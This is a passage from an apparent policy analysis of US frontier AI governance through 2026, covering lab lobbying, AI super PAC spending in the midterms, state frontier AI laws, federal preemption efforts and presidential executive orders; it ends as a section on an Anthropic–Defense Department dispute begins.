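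Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs use, spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, less than Anthropic's $1.97 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That was slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in six months. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and much else, so its total is a poor measure of its interest in frontier AI.

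In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the Project On Government Oversight, the watchdog group that had criticised the Horizon fellowships, tallied lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The three companies together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

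These totals are hard to reconcile with the others. If $7.5 million was a 23 percent rise, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the separate figures for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to company totals that already included them. Whether or not it did, the growth rates should be accurate if POGO counted each quarter the same way.

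In the first quarter of 2026, these three companies, together with Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, employed 307 lobbyists, or more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet and Meta employed well over half of them.

Europe has no close equivalent to the AI lobbying counts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. The figure covers every digital subject, from app stores to online advertising, and is based on what companies declare in the EU's register, so it can't show whether the labs lobby harder in Brussels or Washington.

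Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on lobbying and generally asks for stronger safeguards, so more lobbying does not necessarily mean more opposition to rules. The spending also did not give Anthropic much protection. The government used export controls to take two of its models off the market in the same quarter that the company listed export controls as a lobbying subject. Anthropic may have been lobbying about chip sales to China, which it has long wanted to limit, about its own models, or about both.

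### Who paid for the midterms

Besides lobbying officials, AI companies and their investors tried to influence who won the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited money on an election as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. They have to name their donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret.

*AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes how Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and an open plan to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. The cryptocurrency industry had used a similar strategy in 2024 through the super PAC Fairshake, which raised a huge fund, attacked a few opponents very publicly and rewarded allies in both parties.

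The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A newer group, Innovation Council Action, has the same goal, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

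Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was set up a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. That condition is less restrictive than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up money for campaigns.

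Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Several smaller groups joined in:

- Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed Republicans for the Senate. One of its ads in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.
- Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists, wants stronger regulation.
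- You Can Push Back also concentrates on AI regulation. Its money comes from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and secretly funded groups before the election. The Center treats this as one industry's attempt to buy influence, but the total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents. It also measures donations rather than spending. Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on candidates across 68 seats by election day. Leading the Future alone still had more than $20 million in the bank afterwards.

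Some of the money was hard to trace even after a committee had reported it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), *The Intercept* found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke the disclosure rules.

These totals leave out Elon Musk, who controls xAI and is the largest donor with his own lab. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October, more than everything the Campaign Legal Center counted. It would be wrong to call it all AI money, because Musk also owns rocket and car businesses that depend on government decisions, but leaving it out makes the industry's giving look more evenly divided than it was.

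### The fight over Alex Bores

More than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates, went on Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the June primary effectively decides who wins.

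Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who came second in his primary, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all their primaries.

Leading the Future beat the candidate it most wanted to defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Its $8 million in spending makes more sense as a warning to other state legislators that writing an AI law could end their careers than as an attempt to elect a congressman who would leave the labs alone.

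It is also doubtful that the ads beat Bores. His supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so he should have won if money had decided the race. One election can't show whether only the spending against him worked or voters preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

Bores thought the money had at least made AI a bigger political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of his comments to *The Intercept*. He had a clear motive to say so after losing, but the networks' later spending partly supports his view. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone on competitive races in the general election. Sledge's explanation is that the New York fight and growing public hostility to AI had made the industry's support a liability. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were bound to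 win.

Some of its backers lost interest too. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How the candidates did

Crypto and AI super PACs raised their success rate by putting many small sums behind candidates who were going to win anyway. According to Molly White's tracker, *Election results*, they got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats they spent money on whose primaries had been decided. White classes 61 percent of their contests across the whole election as safe bets, which took only 18 percent of the money.

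Competitive races are a better guide. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, as of the morning after the election, the side these super PACs backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was crypto money, though, and $64 million of it went to a single Senate race in Ohio, so the AI groups' own record is easier to see race by race.

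| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
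| Colorado, 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back spent $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |

The sum for South Carolina comes from Stan, while White puts it nearer $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had called Graham "Data Center Darline", which suggests that being associated with the industry did Graham some harm.

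The groups that wanted stronger rules did better in November, but they also had bad results, as in Alabama. Party explains much of the pattern. Democrats won control of Congress. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, according to *Fortune*'s tally, which Stan cites. A million dollars from an AI group was unlikely to save a Republican that year. So the results are better evidence that the money could not overcome a national swing than that voters were choosing between two AI policies.

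### Two ways to read the spending

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Businesses do employ most of the lobbyists, and Congress has passed no broad AI law. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) also describes a new "power center" in Washington, with many lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars.

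The number of AI lobbyists rose fastest in 2023, by 66 percent, just as Congress began holding hearings on AI in earnest. Companies hire lobbyists when they expect new rules, and Congress passes few laws on most subjects, so a rise in lobbying alongside a lack of AI laws doesn't show that one caused the other.

The other reading is that insiders spend like this because they have lost control, or never had it. Members of a policy monopoly normally keep their disputes private, but Leading the Future attacked a state legislator in the middle of an election campaign. Its main demand, a federal law that overrides the states, also supports this reading because it requires Congress to act. The Senate had already stripped such a provision from a bill before the midterm spending began, and by election day there was still no such law. By contrast, the nuclear companies got the one act of Congress they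 needed in the summer of 1957.

Heavy spending does not by itself show weakness. Oil and drug companies have spent lavishly for decades, as the Campaign Legal Center notes, and they are still widely seen as powerful. A super PAC may also succeed without winning elections, if politicians drop a bill because they fear the PAC. Spending records would not show that influence. But it should have weakened after November, because it depends on the PAC's reputation for carrying out its threats.

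On balance, the election spending is evidence against a closed monopoly, mainly because leaders of the two most prominent labs helped fund rival campaigns. That would be unlikely if one interest dominated the subsystem. OpenAI's president contributed to the campaign against Bores, and Anthropic's chief executive contributed to the one defending him. They disagreed about whether frontier AI needs stronger rules at all, a more basic question than those that divided the atomic insiders of the 1950s.

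The split between OpenAI and Anthropic has limits. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and Anthropic kept its corporate gift out of elections. The two labs also lobby together where their interests coincide. Both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that hired lobbyists to press the White House on data centres in 2025. The atomic insiders also had a shared interest, but they settled their disputes in Washington, while the AI industry spent more than $20 million taking its disputes to voters in Manhattan.

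## State legislatures: bills, votes and attempts to override them

Alex Bores faced millions of dollars in attack ads because he had helped to write a state law on frontier AI. A state can regulate companies that do business there unless federal law prevents it, so people who can't get a rule from Congress can try the New York or California legislature instead. Minnesota's strict radiation limit of 1969 was an early sign that the nuclear monopoly was weakening. State AI laws could be a similar sign if they require more than the labs were already willing to do.

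### Before AI had a policy field of its own

State legislators were passing AI laws well before ChatGPT came out, though not many. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed.

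Using a survey and four case studies, Jacobson and colleagues found that AI had no policy subsystem of its own in those years. No committee was clearly responsible for the issue, interest groups had not settled on their positions, and legislators had few cues from their parties.

In December 2021 the survey team emailed 7,355 state legislators, but only 129 offices in 44 states replied, or about 2 percent. None of those offices was in California or Texas, and the people who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation.

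In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator sponsored a bill on software that courts use to help decide whom to release before trial. His allies first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it wasn't. When opponents objected, he dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers had helped draft it, because its members lose business when courts release people without bail.

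In Colorado in 2021, a bill on insurers' use of algorithms led to a familiar fight between insurance companies and civil rights groups and passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting the use of facial recognition by schools and the police won more Republican support. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses spoke against it, one of them from Clearview AI.

Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping". A group chooses which existing policy field a bill will belong to, rather than looking for a friendlier venue. The sponsor in Idaho, for example, presented his bill as being about government's use of technology, and so avoided the usual arguments about crime.

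The fourth case, in Illinois, suggests that such agreement may not last. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. The parties had agreed easily on disclosure, partly because Republicans could see it as a light burden and Democrats could see it as a first step.

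All four cases concern particular uses of software, and none of the laws governs how a company builds a powerful model. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed. Still, the cases are good evidence that state AI policy had not formed into a subsystem before 2023.

Parinandi and colleagues compared states year by year and found that they were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators didn't want voters to think they were encouraging automation. The inflation result is hard to interpret because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. States with larger economies and states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt a law, but the evidence for these links was weaker.

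Votes on AI bills also became more partisan. By the last year of the data, they divided the parties more, on average, than votes on other subjects. Democrats were more likely to support bills to protect consumers, while support for bills to promote the industry followed no clear party pattern.

A neighbouring state's AI law made no measurable difference. Parinandi said on the Niskanen Center's podcast in August 2025 that states were not yet passing copycat laws, but within months they were doing so for frontier AI.

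### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down fully, according to Digital Trends. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that under the final version, a developer would have faced only court orders and, if its model caused critical harm, a lawsuit. The bill's examples of critical harm included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

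The bill had supporters and opponents both inside and outside the AI industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, but Elon Musk, who owns a lab, supported it. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in Congress, also opposed it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter in favour, along with current and former employees of the leading labs, according to the advocacy site California Compute.

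The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in late August (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). By then the industry was lobbying intensely. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, attributes this to the prospect that, without a federal standard, the bill would become the national one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

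In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used for anything risky. California Compute replied that the state could have passed the bill and widened it later.

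The bill's focus on the largest models was probably not Newsom's main reason for vetoing it, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the most powerful models. The two measures differ far more in the duties they impose than in the models they cover.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It circulated a draft report in March 2025 and finished the report in June. The reviewers named in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) include Bengio, several law professors and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

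In July Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the result "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Its analysis records a Senate vote of 37–0, but the Senate voted before Wiener added the transparency rules, so the vote doesn't show unanimous support for regulating the labs.

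Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Under the law, large developers have to:

- publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
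- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of SB 53, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The law omits two of SB 1047's strongest provisions, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and liability for the harm a model caused. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same change on liability in bills in New York and Michigan.

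The working group is the part of this history most like a closed circle, because a governor chose a few specialists and the legislature followed their advice. But the specialists stepped in after a public fight, and legislators had already passed a stronger bill over the objections of three of the largest labs. If a closed circle had been in control, it should have been able to stop that bill without a veto.

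### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores had written with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. That version would have required transparency and incident reports and barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for months, and in December she signed a version that dropped the bar on releases and was much closer to California's law.

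An audit requirement may also have been removed, though accounts differ. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was "quietly stripped" in talks that industry heavily influenced. The Springfield Business Journal reports that New York's version requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law.

Illinois legislators kept the audits in SB 315. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to NBC News figures reproduced by the blog AnIntent. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but NetChoice, TechNet and other technology trade groups opposed the audits. A TechNet representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, according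 to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The table compares the three laws. The reporting times and penalties come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
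| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | Accounts differ | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The laws are similar enough that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers them a de facto national standard, because labs will offer the same models in all three states as in the rest of the country. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, and a Republican wrote the one in Michigan. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, analysed 1,804 state and federal AI bills with Brown University and found that the bills often borrow language from one another.

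So frontier AI now seems to have a subsystem in the states. Bills now share definitions and duties, and the same labs and trade groups appear in one state capital after another. The near-unanimous votes in Illinois also fit Jacobson and colleagues' finding that both parties can accept disclosure.

### The rest of state AI law

Most state AI bills still do not concern frontier models. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, writes that nearly every state with an active session in 2026 introduced bills to regulate AI. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, wants a consistent national approach, so it has a reason to stress how many different laws there are.

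In September, California's legislature sent Newsom AI bills on employers, health care, advertising and chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). He had already signed one requiring operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits. He also signed two bills on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, one sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors.

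Governors often weakened or stopped the broadest bills. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that legislators have backed away from wide-ranging proposals, such as making developers accountable for bias, and returned with narrower ones. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024, but as of July 2026, AI Law Tracker listed it as taking effect in January 2027.

### How much did the labs have to change?

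Several labs had safety frameworks and voluntary testing commitments before any of these laws. Brookings, a think tank, observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that big companies might want that kind of law.

A lab could drop a voluntary promise whenever it became inconvenient, but the laws now require it to keep a framework in place and publish any important changes. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements may now bring civil liability. Labs must also report incidents they might have preferred to keep quiet, and employees get a protected way to raise concerns.

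But each lab still writes its own framework. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was good enough, so a company that promised little will find the audit easy to pass. The NYU center quotes one lab's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which the lab would satisfy whether or not it consulted anyone.

Minnesota's radiation limit was far stricter than the Atomic Energy Commission's. No state has set a comparable limit on what a frontier model may do, or given an official the power to stop the release of a model because it is too dangerous.

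There may be good reasons for this. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework also gives officials something to work from.

That doesn't fully explain what happened in California and New York. Legislators in both states passed stronger terms, which were dropped after the bills reached the governor. In his veto message, Newsom noted that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies were in California. A governor who worries about losing an industry may give it much of what it wants without belonging to a closed circle. New York comes closer to closed decision-making, because the important changes were negotiated privately after the public votes.

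Illinois is harder to classify. Two leading labs supported a law and got it, as the nuclear companies got their insurance in 1957. But the law imposed an audit that the industry's main trade groups had opposed, so it is a poor example of insiders getting their way as a group. It does show that OpenAI could accept this kind of regulation, after opposing SB 1047 two years earlier.

### Congress tries to override the states

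Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to forbid them. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Ted Cruz led the effort to get the ban through the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and sponsored an amendment to remove the ban. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, joined her.

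An unusually wide coalition opposed the ban, for very different reasons. Republican governors defended their states' powers, attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing their laws, and children's safety groups feared that the ban would protect harmful products. On 1 July the Senate struck the ban by 99 votes to 1, though the margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Few groups in the coalition had a regular part in frontier AI policy, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of outsiders entering an issue once it affects them.

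Supporters of preemption tried again that December to add it to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders had to drop the preemption measure. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, but Illinois and California still passed more of them.

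In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered a narrower version in their draft Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois most. In exchange, the draft would have copied much of those laws into federal law and required independent checks of large labs every six months.

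Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and narrowed the preemption. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

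Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. The draft would let the federal government block models it considered unsafe, a power no state has under the three frontier laws.

Supporters of preemption therefore now have to offer more. In 2025 they offered almost nothing in return for overriding the states, but by September 2026 senators were discussing a federal power to block a model's release. Much of the industry has wanted a national rulebook above all and has repeatedly failed to get one, which is strong evidence against a closed monopoly in Washington. It is weaker evidence that the labs are losing, since some of them also accept federal rules and a final bill could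 drop the blocking power, much as SB 1047 lost its toughest terms.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless it becomes law first, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. CCIA expects more state bills in 2027, according to Jones.

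## Executive orders and their reversal

While Congress argued about overriding the states, two presidents made most federal policy on frontier AI, largely by executive order. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can put duties on a company only where a law already gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it with a signature.

A monopoly's policies should survive a change of president, so such a change is a natural test. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee promoted reactors under all five presidents, from both parties, who held office between 1946 and 1973. Frontier AI has had one comparable test, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025.

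The comparison is a little unfair to AI's insiders. Statutes had created the AEC and the Joint Committee, so no president could abolish them alone. Biden's AI policy rested on an executive order and the labs' promises, which even a well-connected group could lose quickly. Still, insiders with a working monopoly should have been able to get a statute.

### What Biden's order required of the labs

Biden signed order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of its instructions went to agencies. But one section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to demand information from companies. Anyone developing a very powerful general-purpose model had to tell the Commerce Department:

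- what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected that work from theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they were guarding them
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous.

Until Commerce wrote a better definition, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that many. By outside estimates, no model on the market in October 2023 had passed that threshold. Models trained mainly on biological data had a much lower threshold of 10²³. Owners of the largest computing clusters, roughly those with 100,000 such chips in one data centre, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

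A lab whose model did badly in a red-team test had to report the result, but it could still release the model because the order did not let the government stop a release.

### What became of each provision

Trump revoked Biden's order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Some accounts, including AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*, instead credit the revocation to order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed three days later. That order directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI.

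| Part of Biden's order | Force under Biden | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training, weights and red-team results | Binding on companies above the threshold | Ended |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Binding on their owners | Ended |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | Commerce proposed a rule but did not finish it | The instruction ended |
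| Guidelines and facilities for testing models | No duty on companies | Kept, under a renamed testing centre |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Binding on agencies | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A condition of federal research funding | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |

The duties that bound the labs ended. Most of what survived either governed the agencies themselves or depended on the labs' consent. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as the reporting rule, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models it covers.

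Another Biden order lasted longer. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), to speed up the building of AI data centres, partly on federal land. Trump revoked it in July 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on the legal site CounselStack, and that month he issued his own order to speed up data centre permits. Neither president put up much resistance to the labs' need for more computing power.

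### Trump's own orders and plans

Order 14179 also required an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan was the first of several documents with quite different legal weight.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI action plan | 23 July 2025 | None by itself | Trump signed three related orders the same day |
| Order 14365, against state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | Binds agencies but cannot cancel a state law | The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states |
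| National policy framework | 20 March 2026 | None; it makes recommendations to Congress | Congress had passed no such law by early December |
| Order 14409, on testing before release | 2 June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for labs | Officials wrote the confidential framework of August |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | No power over companies of its own | Trump named a leader and members |

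The action plan kept the government's testing centre working with the labs on national security risks. One of the orders Trump signed alongside it required agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. This was an early sign that he would use government purchasing to influence what labs built.

The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding some federal grants from states with such laws. *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order* (AI for Lawyers) compares it with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down. A president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and the Senate had already voted down a ban on state AI laws. But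 Truman took direct control of private companies, while Trump's order relied mostly on lawsuits, which made it legally safer and also much weaker. New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier AI laws after he signed it.

The four-page March 2026 framework asked Congress to override state laws, protect children online and shield developers from liability when other people misuse their models. It advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Scott Wallsten points out in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* that the framework did not mention safety tests for frontier models. Former federal regulators Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer objected in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that the framework listed AI's harms but ignored the few companies whose decisions caused them.

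Ten weeks later Trump signed an order on the subject the framework had left out. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) called the June order "light-touch", while *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) called it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight. Both descriptions are fair, because the administration had done so little toward oversight before. The Congressional Research Service found some of the June order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order.

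Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media five days after he and the heads of the AI companies signed their voluntary accord. By then he had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

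Kupor used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped to fund Leading the Future, so the group includes at least one former industry insider. Trump also told the Force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. If it does, it would hear from a wider circle than the summer's talks included.

### What neither president changed

The reversal looks less complete from a lab's point of view. Under both presidents, a lab could release a model without a licence, and government testing normally needed the lab's agreement. Labs made voluntary safety promises to Biden in 2023 and to Trump in 2026. The one federal duty Biden imposed on them disappeared. One could conclude that the labs' main interest, deciding for themselves when to release a model, was safe whoever won the election.

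The lack of licensing is weak evidence for this, because inaction would have produced the same result. A general licence would probably need an act of Congress, and Congress passed very little on AI. Not all the labs wanted to avoid a licence, since Altman had asked Congress for one in 2023. The end of the reporting rule also has a simple political explanation, since Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order.

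Voluntary testing is a better example of continuity. It survived under a president who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy, and the labs presumably preferred it to compulsory testing. But it was also the work of a small group of government specialists who had their own reasons to continue it, so it fits the account of closed technical venues about as well as the account of a monopoly.

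The clearest sign of the industry's influence is the June order, which Trump postponed in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called the final text "a minor win for the tech industry" because it cut the government's preview of a new model from 90 days to 30. He thought the rest was much the same as in earlier drafts, including parts the industry had complained about. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), Pompilio also found the text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

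Cooksey describes the 90-day preview as already voluntary, whereas The Next Web called it mandatory. They may have seen different drafts. In both accounts, the executives got a change by persuading the president, who could have refused.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the spring of 2026 the administration tried to cut a leading lab off from all government business. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

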